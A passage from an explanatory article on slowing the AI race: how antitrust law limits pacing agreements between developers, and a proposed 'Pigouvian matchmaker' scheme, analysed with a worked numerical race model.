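Other critics think the November proposal does too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Unlike a voluntary accord, either law would bind a reluctant company in the United States, though not a developer in China.

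### Why competition law gets in the way

Rivals that agree to delay their products may break competition law even if they do it for safety. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar ban. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a society of engineers could not defend its ban on price competition among members by arguing that competition would lead to unsafe work. A developer can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did, and explain why in public. The legal risk begins when rivals agree on how long to wait or how large a model to train.

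Uncertainty about the law may also deter safer forms of cooperation. A March 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argued that this uncertainty may discourage developers from evaluating models together. The center adds that the harm is hard to see because the affected projects never begin.

Companies and governments have several ways round the obstacle:

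- *Joint research.* The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires US courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. Companies that notify the authorities risk paying only actual damages instead of three times as much. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University ties the case for such cooperation to work done before a product reaches the market. The Act could help with shared safety tests, but probably not with a promise to stop training.
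- *Emergency agreements.* Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can approve voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and the participants get a defence against antitrust claims. The government would have to decide that AI posed such a threat.
- *A new exemption.* Congress could permit agreements on pace for a limited time, with officials at the meetings and a ban on discussing prices.
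- *Regulation.* If the state sets the limit, each company simply obeys the law and needs no agreement with its rivals.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Supervision matters because AI developers that met to discuss safety could agree to do less than each would have done alone. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

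Regulation is the best of these routes for a coalition, because it also covers companies that refuse. But The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would protect large developers from new competitors that cannot afford to comply. Members could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to frontier training runs, which small companies cannot afford anyway. If members preferred an exemption, each would have to grant it, because an American exemption would not protect a company from a European fine.

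### Deals between pairs of rivals

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme that needs no government to compel anyone. An independent matchmaker finds two developers that would gain by sharing compute, data or designs. It arranges the deal, checks that both keep to it and charges a fee, which it spends on safety research. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for charging people for the harm they do to others.

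Kapelko builds on a 2025 model by Tan, in which developers race even when they expect to lose by it. Launching a system costs I. The system has a chance π of being safe, in which case it creates a value V. The first developer to launch gets most of this value, and the other gets a share S. If the system is unsafe, each loses D. The model gives two levels of V:

developers race above I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)

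coming first is worth it only above (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ ((1 − S) × π)

Suppose I is 10, D is 100, π is 50 per cent and S is 20 per cent. Developers start racing when the value passes 33, but even the winner expects a loss until the value reaches 150. At a value of 100, the winner expects to lose 20 and the other developer 40, so each still wants to be first because the winner loses less. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Safety research shrinks the region by raising π. If I, D and S stay the same, it disappears when π reaches about 97 per cent.

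The matchmaker has to attract developers before they start racing. Suppose two developers whose projects are worth 30 each could raise that value by 10 per cent by cooperating, a combined gain of 6. If the matchmaker charges them a fee of 4, split equally, each keeps 1. Either could save its 2 by dealing directly with its partner next time, but the matchmaker would then exclude it from later deals. A developer that expected one deal a year, and valued each year's gain at 90 per cent of the previous year's, would lose future gains worth 9 to save that 2.

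Cooperation also speeds up the race, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm that the deal adds:

fee = λ × (1 − π) × D × 2 × (k − 1) ÷ μ

Here λ is the rate at which safety research makes a system safer, k − 1 is the proportional gain from the deal, and μ is the yearly growth in the projects' value. If developers do two years of safety research before launch, a π of 50 per cent implies λ is about 0.35. With yearly growth of 20 per cent, the fee is about 17, which nobody would pay for a gain of 6. A fee of 4 would attract developers but cover less than a quarter of the harm.

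Kapelko assumes that large developers would gain far more from a deal than any reasonable fee would cost them. In this example, under his formulas, the correct fee is affordable only if each developer would lose less than about 35 in a catastrophe, little more than the value of one project. The assumption therefore looks weakest for the worst catastrophes, which are the main reason to want such a scheme.

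The safety fund could also backfire, because research into how models work can help developers build stronger ones. Kapelko shows that if too much of the research has this effect, more deals cannot make safety catch up with capability. He would therefore fund only projects that tests show are largely unrelated to general capability. Even when the research does no such harm, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed to close the suicide region by only about 29 per cent if safety research starts from a low level.

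A developer that wants no partner can ignore the matchmaker, pay nothing and keep racing. Kapelko also leaves government AI programmes as an open problem, arguing that they would lose little by staying out because export controls and political rivalry already rule out most cooperation between American and Chinese projects. Deals among the largest American developers would be easier to arrange but would still have to satisfy competition law.
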